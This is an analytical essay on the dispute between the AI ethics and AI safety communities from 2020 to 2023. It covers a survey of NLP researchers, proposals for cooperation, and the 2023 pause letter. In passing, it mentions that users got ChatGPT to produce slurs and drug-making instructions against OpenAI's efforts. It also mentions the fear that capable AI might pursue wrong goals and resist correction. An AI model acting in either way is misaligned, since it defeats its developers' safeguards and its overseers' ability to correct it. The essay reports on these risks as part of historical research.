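Researchers were less divided into two camps than the public argument suggested. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the field from May and June 2022, which Bowman helped organise. Its results cover 327 people who had each co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. The percentages it reports exclude respondents who declined to take a side.

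| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence over the field | 74% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% |
| The carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern | 60% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
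| A model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | 17% |

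Michael and colleagues also asked people to guess how others would answer. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree with the last statement, but only 17% did, the largest gap between guess and result in the survey. They also underestimated opposition to the focus on scale, guessing that 58% would object when 72% did.

People who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less likely to think the field was too focused on scale (−0.35). These correlations are moderate, and Michael and colleagues warned against sorting individuals into camps.

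The organisers then looked for opinions that tended to go together. In the strongest grouping, the belief that models understand language went with the beliefs that carbon is not a major concern and that the emphasis on scale is about right. In the next strongest, concern about AGI went with concern about carbon and the view that releasing easily misused systems is unethical. In a third, disappointment with much current research went with the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. People from under-represented minorities were more likely than others to think such a catastrophe possible (53%). The organisers suggested this might be because existing technology had often harmed those groups most.

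Some researchers in the survey held worries from both sides at once, but the evidence is limited. Each grouping explained only 5% to 12% of the variation in answers. Americans and probably Twitter users were over-represented. The organisers deliberately left "understand" and "AGI" undefined, and some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" set the bar too high. The survey covered language researchers in general, few of whom belonged to either the AI ethics or the AI safety community.

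### How the forecasts look in late 2026

By December 2026 the forecast in the octopus story has failed. Language models can give usable advice in emergencies, add three and five, write software and prove theorems. None of the leading models relies on hand-built grammatical structures, although half of those surveyed in 2022 thought some important practical problems would require representations grounded in linguistic theory.

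Supporters of scaling can't use the success of current products to refute the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning, because hardly any company now relies on text alone. Companies also train models on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on whether the code the models write works. GPT-3's arithmetic is a clearer counterexample because GPT-3 was trained only on text, but it is a much narrower one.

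Safety researchers were right to expect that scaling would keep working. But their fear that a machine might seize power also depends on capable systems pursuing the wrong goals and resisting correction, and higher scores on mathematics tests are not evidence that they will.

Three questions about meaning remain open. The first is whether an internal model of the world learned mostly from text should count as meaning or as an excellent substitute. The answer depends partly on the definition, so 51% agreement in a survey that left the word undefined could not settle it. The second is what evidence would decide the matter, since only 36% of those surveyed thought that tests conducted entirely in text could measure understanding. The third is who, if anyone, intends what a chatbot writes, which matters more when the text is good enough to act on. Bender and Koller's definition requires a communicator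 who intends to convey something, and companies still have not settled who is responsible for what a model writes.

Critics of AI companies no longer need to argue that models are weak. For example, AlgorithmWatch campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, and its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to the outsized attention paid to superintelligence because "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". The paper also takes long-term risks seriously.

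### Four proposals for cooperation

Several scholars had argued for cooperation between the two communities before or during the dispute at Google. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called them presentists, who want attention on existing AI, and futurists, who want it on radically transformative AI. He found it ironic that the principle that all people count equally leads presentists to oppose racial bias but leads futurists, who extend it to everyone who might ever live, to treat today's bias as a minor matter.

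Baum proposed instead to distinguish people who build AI for its intellectual interest from those who want it to benefit society, whether now or in the distant future. He suggested that the second group work together on professional norms, policy, and technical research that helps both near-term and long-term causes. His example of shared research was the 2016 list of safety problems by Amodei and colleagues. He advised starting with present harms because computer scientists and politicians find them easier to care about, and some of the people recruited this way might later take an interest in the distant future.

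Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each community would benefit from reading the other's work. Policies and collaborations formed now will affect what can be done about advanced AI later, and people working on present problems can use long-term forecasts. GPT-3 supports the second point, since critics who wanted to know which harms would grow with model size could have learned a good deal from people who took scaling seriously.

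In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate choices: whether to study current or much more advanced systems, whether to study immediate or distant effects, how much uncertainty to accept, and whether to concentrate on the most extreme harms. Researchers can combine these choices in many ways. Injustice caused by a simple algorithm could last for generations, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought such long-term effects of existing systems were neglected. They traced much of the disagreement to beliefs about how fast AI would improve, since people who expected rapid progress would find preparing for advanced AI more urgent.

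They also showed how the labels made people misread one another. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which most experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. The two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

Stix and Maas (2021) made the fourth and most practical proposal in *Bridging the Gap*, published on 7 January 2021, five weeks after Gebru's dismissal. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They thought the two AI communities could cooperate in this way on selected policies while keeping their separate views. They wanted this done soon, because the opportunity to shape AI policy might close as attitudes hardened.

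These ideas reached readers on both sides. The June 2020 edition of *The State of AI Ethics Report* summarised Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper and called the divide artificial. In May 2021, two months after the Stochastic Parrots paper appeared at FAccT, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* summarised Stix and Maas's proposal. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Link and commentary Beyond Near- and Long-Term* described several of Prunkl and Whittlestone's points as interesting and probably valuable. This coverage does not show how many people changed their plans.

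### Could both sides have backed the same rule?

In 2021, the two communities could have jointly proposed a rule requiring developers to document a project and submit it to outside reviewers before starting any training run above a certain amount of computing power. The limit would apply to computing power because, as Switch Transformer showed, the number of parameters is a poor guide to the electricity a model needs.

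| Before training, the developer must | Why an ethics researcher might want this | Why a safety researcher might want this |
|---|---|---|
| Document the training text | People can trace a harmful output to its source | Evaluators can look for dangerous material the model may learn |
| Estimate the computing power, electricity and cost | The public can weigh emissions against benefits | Outsiders know that a more capable model is coming |
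| Imagine with reviewers how the project might fail | Affected people are heard while plans can still change | Somebody considers loss of control before the system exists |
| Answer the reviewers' objections before starting | Companies find it harder to ignore critics | Safety research gets more time |

This arrangement doesn't require anyone to decide whether language models understand anything. The rule saves money and electricity that would have gone into an oversold product if the critics are right, and it allows more time if the safety researchers are right. It looks unattractive mainly to someone who expects scaling to work and the results to be good, a view closer to the survey's strongest grouping than to either of the others.

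The agreement would be harder to maintain once reviewers had to make decisions. A company could document all its training text, meet its environmental commitments and still build a model that greatly worried safety researchers. Another might build a system that posed no risk of escaping control but treated some groups of people badly. The reviewers would need a standard for refusing permission, and to set one they would have to consider the reasons that the agreement had left out. Vague wording would make the rule easier to adopt but harder to enforce. A computing limit would also miss small harmful products, such as the face analysis programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, so ethics researchers would still need other rules.

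Publicity would be harder still. To win support, safety researchers would have to say that language models might soon become dangerously capable. Bender and Koller had complained that exaggerated descriptions of such models fed hype in the press, so an ethics campaigner could reasonably fear that the joint campaign would advertise the companies' products. Safety campaigners would hear their allies tell reporters that the models were glorified autocomplete. A legislator might well ask which of them was right. The campaigners could answer that the rule is worth having in either case, but that is hard to argue alongside people who think your reasons are mistaken.

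Researchers' support would also have depended on the form of the rule. Only 41% of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 wanted government regulation, so conferences and public funders might have been better places to start than parliaments. They could have required the documents for publication or for access to public computers, although a company that needed neither could have ignored the requirement.

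Both communities had access to the reasons for such a rule by March 2021. Bender and colleagues had asked for documentation, energy estimates and pre-mortems. In November 2020, Andrew Critch had argued on the AI Alignment Forum that society would eventually need rules for computing power. The communities' opposite beliefs about larger models made a joint campaign awkward but gave neither side a reason to reject the other's proposals.

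## Jobs, politics and priorities that kept safety researchers away

Disagreement about what language models would become made it awkward, though not impossible, for AI safety researchers to support the critics at Google. Many had other reasons to keep away, including their jobs, a dislike of political quarrels and firm views about which dangers mattered most. Nobody surveyed them about the dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, so the evidence comes from their careers, what some of them wrote later and academic research on their community.

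### How people joined the AI safety community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical computer science student who is interested in the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds web forums about the future of AI. The student then takes a job building large language models at a technology company and spends free time reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Ahmed and her four co-authors considered this close to a path people in the field really follow.

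A study in the journal *First Monday* describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: careers advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer could get reading, friends, a career plan and eventually a salary from the same circle of people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code for the field, highlights the study's evidence that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and the risk that such a close group will come to think alike.

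Safety researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. They were also less likely to meet ethics researchers. In February 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described AI safety as a young field with no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the big machine learning conferences. Ethics researchers who wanted to meet safety researchers had no equivalent of FAccT to attend.

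The study is better evidence of how people joined the community than of why they kept quiet in 2020. Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that her team began work in 2022, after the dispute at Google. Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was enlarging the community that year, until his exchange went bankrupt. The study appeared in a special issue on ideology and the consolidation of power in AI, alongside an essay co-written by Gebru (dblp), so it came from the critics' side of the argument. Ahmed nevertheless described most of the safety researchers she had interviewed as earnest, and said that some did not believe in longtermism. She still called the findings of those interviews preliminary in a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025).

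### Jobs at the companies building large models

Several of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper had worked on AI safety. Tom Brown, the first author, and Dario Amodei, the last, had both worked on the 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from human judgements. Daniel Ziegler was the lead author of a 2019 paper that applied the same method to language models. They were scaling up language models themselves, so they could hardly have joined a protest against scaling.

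Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, the month Gebru lost her job, and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. Among the founders, Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark had written the GPT-3 paper with him, and Chris Olah had been joint lead author of the 2016 list of safety problems. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Clark had commented on a draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper and publicly defended Gebru, and within months he was helping to start a company that went on to build some of the world's largest language models.

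Anthropic's founders had reportedly worried about OpenAI's turn towards profit. According to The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, they justified building powerful AI despite fearing it by arguing that researchers have to study the most advanced models to understand the risks. On this reasoning, some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, just as GPT-2 had mostly lacked GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, so a safety researcher who wants to examine one must work for one of those organisations or start another.

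Each new company founded on this reasoning also adds a competitor, which leaves the others less time to be careful. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, raised a different doubt in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She suspected that people often overrate the benefit of having someone with their own values do a particular job. If superhuman machines pursue bad goals whatever their makers intend, the good intentions of the person who switches one on will make very little difference. She was not certain, though, and wrote that she would still pay a lot to be in the room and try.

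Safety researchers had social and career ties to the companies building large models. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI safety to a world where oil companies and environmental campaigners went to the same parties as equally beloved parts of one "fossil fuel community" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He said two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which he considered the two biggest companies making AI more capable. Ahmed told Overthink that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Charitable funders faced a conflict between making AI safer and supporting the laboratories that were making it more powerful, according to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*. It also found that their grants focused unusually heavily on technical questions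 and neglected social ones.

Employment cannot fully explain why safety researchers kept their distance, because Gebru and Mitchell worked for a company that was scaling language models and criticised it anyway. Several DeepMind scientists signed the open letter supporting Gebru. Safety researchers at universities and non-profit institutes, who had no corporate employer to offend, were mostly as quiet as those at OpenAI.

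A hope that safety researchers share with AI developers may explain their distance from the ethics critique better than salaries do. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, argues that both groups want a technological utopia and see AI as the most useful tool for creating it. Oil executives and environmentalists share no such goal. Someone with this hope would want AI companies to succeed, but more safely, and would find little to like in a paper that called much of those companies' research a dead end.

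The companies' influence therefore better explains why safety researchers didn't oppose scaling than why they didn't defend Gebru. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with members of the safety community between March 2023 and February 2024, some of whom named support for the leading AI companies as one of the community's mistakes. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and by then they had seen a commercial race that was much harder to foresee in 2020.

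### Why few safety researchers asked for a slowdown

Grace's definition of a slowdown included not only a ban but also moving people and money away from very large models because of widespread concern about them, which is close to what Bender and colleagues wanted. But according to Grace, safety researchers around her had usually dismissed, without much thought, the idea of actively slowing AI.

Safety researchers commonly feared that machine learning researchers would treat them as enemies and stop listening. They also feared that if American companies slowed down, China or a less careful company would build the most powerful systems first. Grace quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and make AI researchers see people like him as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

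The argument about goodwill left out a large part of the field. Gebru and Mitchell were machine learning researchers, and so were many of the thousands who signed the letter supporting Gebru. Safety researchers who defended the two might have gained goodwill there. They mainly risked losing the goodwill of the people building the largest models, who were often their colleagues and whom they most wanted to influence.

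Grace tested the argument about competition with a game. Two rivals each decide whether to build a powerful system. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units. She then added a chance, p, that if anybody builds, both sides lose everything. These are your expected results:

| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| You wait | −10 | 0 |

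With no risk of disaster, building is the better choice whether or not the rival builds. Grace also worked out the case in which p is 50%. Building alone then gives −1, while waiting gives 0 if the rival also waits. If the rival builds, building too gives −6 and waiting gives −10, so your best choice is to copy the rival. With her numbers, this holds whenever p is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% it is always better to build, and above 90% it is always better to wait.

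Grace had invented the numbers, and the game does not refute the case for racing. According to this table, someone who puts the risk at 10%, as many worried researchers did, should race. But the table leaves out safety research, which can help both sides. In a more detailed model, Grace set the chance of doom at only 7% and assumed that half of one side's safety work would benefit the other. The careful side still did best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it was then certain to lose the race. Fear of China was a reason to do this kind of calculation, but many people apparently never did it.

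Grace called slowing AI a "quasi-taboo" subject, and Häggström remembers something similar. Others in the community rejected the word because they had discussed slowing AI for years and thought it a bad idea. Open discussion was popular when it came. In *Slowing Down AI*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, an April 2022 post on how to discourage people from dangerous AI research has 679 points, and Grace's post from that December has 551. Some of those votes came after opinion had shifted, but the scores suggest that people had kept quiet partly because they expected more disapproval than they would have met.

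This reluctance is one of the strongest explanations for the silence about scaling. Safety researchers felt it whether or not a company paid their salary, and it predated the Stochastic Parrots paper. It does not explain why they ignored the paper's requests for documentation and early consultation, which did not require anyone to stop scaling.

### Avoiding race, gender and party politics

LessWrong discouraged arguments about current politics. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer", a 2007 essay that became standard reading there, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people use political arguments as weapons for their own side and stop caring whether they are true. He advised writers to take their examples from other subjects where possible. The rule helped strangers discuss difficult questions without dividing into parties, but it also made it hard to discuss a dispute that involved race and gender.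 The Google employee who raised the dismissals on LessWrong concluded that people were afraid to say anything that others might call political.

On 13 February 2021, six days before Google dismissed Mitchell, the New York Times published a critical article about Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's earlier blog, which many safety researchers read. The article dealt partly with the blog's tolerance of extreme views on race and gender, so safety researchers had reason to fear hostile readers if they commented on a dispute about racism the following week. However, no safety researcher is known to have given the article as a reason for keeping quiet about Gebru, and most of the silence came before it was published.

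Safety researchers' training may also have kept them away. Ahmed and her co-authors found that people in AI safety had mostly studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, though some were philosophers. Few would have had professional experience judging claims of discrimination. Many also valued the community as a place to talk about AI catastrophe without stigma, and those who already felt ridiculed for worrying about it may not have wanted to defend the ethics critique as well.

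Those who stayed silent may have agreed with Gebru about race or the climate. The Google employee called these "the boring central parts of the culture war", expected huge majorities of Google's staff to agree with Gebru, and was puzzled that Google would pick a fight over them.

Dislike of politics best explains the silence about the dismissals, because it is the reason people gave at the time, but it is a poor explanation for the neglect of the paper. A forum could have discussed ways for developers to document their training text, or whether larger models leaked more private information, without taking a side on Google's treatment of women.

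### Ranking extinction above bias and emissions

Effective altruists choose causes by asking how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how much progress extra effort would bring) and how neglected it is. In the usual mathematical version, the three answers multiply:

Good done by an extra hour = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage solved by a 1% increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort from an extra hour)

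The last term is neglectedness. One more hour increases total effort by 1% in a field that has received 100 hours, but by only 0.001% in one that has received 100,000. According to Ahmed, people in AI safety reasoned that everybody was working on ethics and hardly anybody on preventing extinction.

The first term also strongly favours work on extinction. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, and a longtermist also counts everyone who might be born later. Biased software can ruin a person's life, and a training run adds to climate change, but neither can match those numbers in this kind of calculation. A researcher who accepted the calculation might consider Gebru's work good and still think time spent on it was wasted.

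Others in the community described the dismissals in the same terms. The LessWrong reader who chose to look away called the affair "not tractable for me" and an opportunity cost. The Google employee, who also ranked climate change low, thought the ranking depended on how easily people could influence emissions, a factual question that new evidence might answer differently. The employee did not think Gebru's work had changed the answer, and had not heard anyone else say even that. Nobody seems to have checked the ranking against the new evidence on AI's energy use before applying it.

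The calculations are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Nobody could measure how much an hour of alignment research in 2020 lowered the chance of extinction, and if the effect was almost nothing, the estimate of 80 million lives should be much smaller. How neglected a field is also changes over time. Ahmed pointed out in 2024 that AI safety had received so much money that its members could no longer call it neglected.

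Andrew Critch's November 2020 essay shows a larger gap in this reasoning. Critch cared deeply about preventing extinction, and he valued accountability and fairness research because it might help. The reasoning is also about how to spend a career, so it does not justify refusing to sign an open letter, which takes five minutes.

Some safety researchers also doubted that companies' ethics teams were there to do ethics. The Google employee thought companies kept such teams partly for "PR maintenance by keeping them from being too evil". A Microsoft employee who replied suspected that their company's concern for privacy was partly an opportunistic attack on Google and Facebook, which earn more from personalised advertising.

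Ethics researchers shared this suspicion of corporate money, as the complaints about sponsorship at FAccT showed, so it could have brought the two sides together. The suspicion also did not fit this case. A team that Google kept only for its reputation would not have written a paper that Google wanted to suppress, and Google damaged its reputation for months by getting rid of the team's leaders.

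The ranking explains most of the indifference to the Stochastic Parrots paper among people who had read a summary of it. It explains less of the silence about the firings, because safety researchers who wanted companies to tolerate warnings had a stake in how companies treated the last employees to give them.

### Critics who regarded safety as hype

Some critics thought AI safety helped the AI companies. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, written after ChatGPT appeared, argues that a machine can cause a catastrophe only if people give it control over money, electricity or important decisions. In its view, constant talk about how powerful AI will be encourages people to believe that it is fit for such decisions, so the warnings make the danger more likely. The essay also compares the main method for aligning chatbots to a marketing focus group. People or another AI program compare pairs of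 answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the preferred kind. The essay argues that this makes a better product but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

Calling for a halt might not have satisfied these critics. Ahmed told Overthink that in Gebru's view even people who want to stop AI are promoting hype, because they describe the systems as so powerful that they must be stopped. Ahmed linked this to what the computer scientist Deborah Raji calls the fallacy of functionality, the assumption that a product works as advertised. By this standard, safety researchers who opposed scaling because it could make AI dangerously powerful would have had to give up that reason to join the critics.

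Working for AI companies made safety researchers look even less like allies. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue of *First Monday* containing Ahmed's study, wrote that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seemed to limit what computer scientists could publish. People who held that view would naturally have been wary of a researcher paid by OpenAI, even a sympathetic one.

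The charge of hype is serious, but a warning can attract investors and still be true. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also had to describe the weapons as powerful. Safety researchers' careers support the claim that companies benefited from the field, but they do not show that the researchers invented the danger to help those companies.

Most of these criticisms also date from 2023 and 2024, too late to have discouraged anyone in December 2020. One earlier example is the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's 2015 essay "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", which argued, in Ahmed's summary, that effective altruism let people feel radical while preserving the status quo. Bender and Koller complained about hype in 2020, but they were criticising exaggerated claims about language understanding, and the Stochastic Parrots paper did not attack AI safety.

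Gebru's supporters invited support by publishing a letter that anybody could sign, and thousands of people outside Google signed it. Unfriendliness from AI ethics researchers is therefore the weakest of the explanations for why safety researchers kept apart in 2020 and 2021, though it became a stronger one as the dispute went on.

### What an alliance in 2021 would have required

The two sides could have written a joint statement without agreeing on which danger was worse. Stix and Maas had described how groups can back the same policy for different reasons, and Critch had given a reason that someone worried about extinction could use. OpenAI's employees would not have had to join, because universities and non-profit institutes employed enough safety researchers to write the statement. Some of those researchers, though, would have worried about funders who also supported the companies.

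Safety researchers who wanted help from Gebru's former colleagues with rules for large models would have had to say something about Gebru. Those colleagues would have had little reason to trust people who would not mention what had happened to them. Safety researchers could have spoken up without taking a position on diversity programmes. On Twitter, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind had defended researchers' freedom to discuss the ethics of AI, which safety researchers inside companies needed just as much.

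Safety researchers would also have had to make a harder change and put public pressure on the companies building the largest models. A joint demand for documentation and outside review before training would have delayed OpenAI and DeepMind, where many of their friends worked, and ended the hope of winning those companies over by friendly persuasion alone. In 2022, Grace suggested a way round this. She complained that people who worried about betraying AI researchers always asked what the safety community could do, and forgot that anyone else could campaign for a slowdown. People outside the community were already asking companies in 2021 to stop making models ever larger, and safety researchers who did not want to lead could have supported them.

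The critics would have had to work with people who expected language models to become dangerously powerful, without dismissing every such forecast as advertising. Few people asked them to in 2021, so nobody knows how many would have agreed. Safety researchers began to discuss a slowdown openly in April 2022, more than a year after Mitchell's dismissal, and by the end of that year the two communities were arguing in public.

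## From open hostility in 2022 to the pause letter of 2023

In January 2022 Timnit Gebru turned from criticising Google to attacking longtermism, which was behind much of AI safety. In a series of tweets she quoted an essay in the online magazine Aeon by Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had become one of the movement's harshest critics. The tweets grew out of a conversation about people who compared sentient AI systems to people with disabilities, which everyone in the conversation considered harmful. Most safety researchers had kept quiet when Google dismissed Gebru, but their community responded much more quickly when she criticised it.

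### The Effective Altruism Forum debates how to answer Gebru

A reader posted about the tweets on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for a kind and thoughtful reply, because many AI researchers respected Gebru and personal attacks would make the movement look bad. Habiba Islam, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, answered on Twitter. She agreed that people should also work on the present harms of technology, and described effective altruists as caring people who did more than crunch numbers.

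One forum member thought Islam had conceded too much. The commenter argued that critics vastly overstated the present harms of technology, and that work on those harms was unlikely to do as much good as work on poverty, factory farming or human extinction. The commenter also thought Gebru relied on emotional appeals, and wanted a polite but firm defence of effective altruism. Someone later replied that the comment had aged well. But the commenter ranked bias below extinction without estimating the harms, as others had long done.

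Others complained that critics were attacking a caricature. They added that even someone who cared only about people alive today had a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. This was the forum's best argument, but it did not address Torres's other complaint, that longtermists ignored structural injustice and undervalued the developing world.

Gebru had some admirers on the forum. In *How to engage with AI 4 social justice actors*, one member called her and Margaret Mitchell natural allies who "should be given as much support as possible", and described their dismissals as unfair. The member was dismayed that Gebru had tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit", and asked how the two groups could work together. A commenter suggested that Gebru had probably made up her mind, and that any answer should be written for the people reading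 the exchange. Safety researchers had mostly failed to offer support like the member's in December 2020, and by the time the post appeared, Gebru regarded the movement as part of the problem.

### Piper, Aaronson and Alexander on the quarrel

On 10 August 2022, Kelsey Piper brought the dispute to general readers in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, an article for the news site Vox (Piper 2022). Piper pointed out that the two groups were often working on similar problems.

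Piper also included Jack Clark's admission that some people working on long-term AI policy ignored immediate harms. Clark had defended Gebru in 2020 and had since co-founded Anthropic. He knew the long-term policy community well and had no reason to embarrass it, so his remark is better evidence of neglect than a critic's would be.

Piper compared AI with climate change, where people worried about present damage and people worried about future damage mostly regard each other as allies. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page about her article, also titled *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, one reader argued that the two cases differ because governments know how to cut emissions. The United States had just passed a law that forecasters expected to cut its emissions by 40%. Nobody had a comparable solution to the alignment problem, the reader wrote, and the possible damage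 had no upper limit, while AI ethics dealt with limited problems. This helps explain why the two groups found it hard to agree on a remedy, but not why they disliked each other.

The dislike was obvious to a newcomer, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing who was spending a year at OpenAI. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk he gave to the effective altruism club at the University of Texas at Austin in November 2022, he called AI ethics and AI alignment "two communities that despise each other" and compared them to the rival rebel groups in a Monty Python film. Only months earlier, he had thought the two names meant nearly the same thing.

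Aaronson said, in what he called a radical oversimplification, that each side thought the other had missed the point. He added that ethics researchers were almost all on the political left, while alignment researchers were often centrists or libertarians. The small survey of FAccT members fits his description of ethics researchers. But he had worked on AI safety for only five months, so "despise" is one observer's impression and may describe the loudest members of each group better than the rest.

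Aaronson wanted a single scientific field that covered every worry about AI, from the most immediate to the most speculative. He had known about alignment research since about 2006 but had kept his distance because it had neither experiments nor rigorous mathematics. He thought that a field without them could end up working on whatever its influential leaders called important. GPT-3 had changed his mind because researchers could now test a safety measure on a real system. Alignment researchers were starting to study the same language models that ethics researchers had been criticising.

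Aaronson gave his lecture just after the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and had been thinking of entering an essay contest run by Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Soon afterwards, Gebru's Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* argued that effective altruism's influence on AI research had helped create a race to develop harmful systems. She had some evidence, since the movement had donated to OpenAI and contributed money and staff to Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's fraud showed that the movement could misjudge a donor, but it had no bearing on whether advanced AI was dangerous.

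By then, safety researchers were becoming less reluctant to discuss a slowdown. Scott Alexander and Katja Grace both treated it as a serious option in essays published that year.

On 12 December, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alexander asked the two sides to stop fighting. People had already found ways to make the chatbot produce racist slurs or explain how to cook methamphetamine, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent it. As Häggström recounts, Alexander argued that those who wanted less racist AI now and those who feared "murderbots in twenty years" should join forces immediately, because the leading companies did not know how to control their systems and neither group would get what it wanted until they did.

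Alexander's example was well chosen, but it fitted safety researchers' worries better than those of the ethics researchers he was trying to recruit. A chatbot that produces slurs against its maker's wishes is a failure of control, whereas the word filter that removed gay people's writing from training text worked as its developers had specified. Ethics researchers therefore also needed a way to influence what the companies wanted, which his appeal did not offer.

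### What the pause letter asked for

In March 2023 many safety researchers demanded the kind of restraint that their community had avoided discussing two years earlier. They signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks.

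The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules, which outside experts would enforce through audits. Researchers could continue with other work on AI, including efforts to make existing systems more accurate and transparent. The signatories described this as stepping back from "the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". They also asked for longer-lasting measures:

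- regulators dedicated to AI, who would keep track of highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods of telling synthetic material from real material
- audits, certification, and legal liability for harm caused by AI
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to help society cope with economic and political disruption

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter gave reasons from both sides of the dispute. It asked whether machines should be allowed to fill the world with propaganda and replace people in fulfilling jobs, and whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important at some point, and replied that the time had come.

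The list of prominent signatories shows how far safety researchers had moved. It included Andrew Critch, Olle Häggström, Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, safety researchers at DeepMind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2019 that the two communities should read each other's work, also signed. So did people with other concerns, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the British robot ethics professor Alan Winfield. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak got most of the attention. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

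Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He suggested in Time magazine that preventing disaster might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign either, and no leading company paused.

### The Stochastic Parrots authors reply

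The letter's first footnote lists twelve works in support of the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks". The list is alphabetical, so the Stochastic Parrots paper comes first, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It also includes DeepMind's 2021 catalogue of harms. The institute was right to credit Bender and her co-authors with an early warning about large language models. But they had described the risks of programs they thought did not understand language, and had not presented those programs as rivals to human intelligence, so the footnote made their paper seem to support a belief they rejected.

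Bender immediately complained that the letter, presented as a warning about AI's dangers, fed the hype about the technology (Fortune, 2023). In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she called some of its claims "unhinged". Margaret Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter served the priorities of the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

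Another researcher cited in the same footnote, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had co-written a paper on how existing AI could contribute to existential risk. In PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, she objected that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as climate change, and that less extreme risks deserved more attention. Her criticism is useful because she took existential risk seriously and still found the letter's emphasis wrong.

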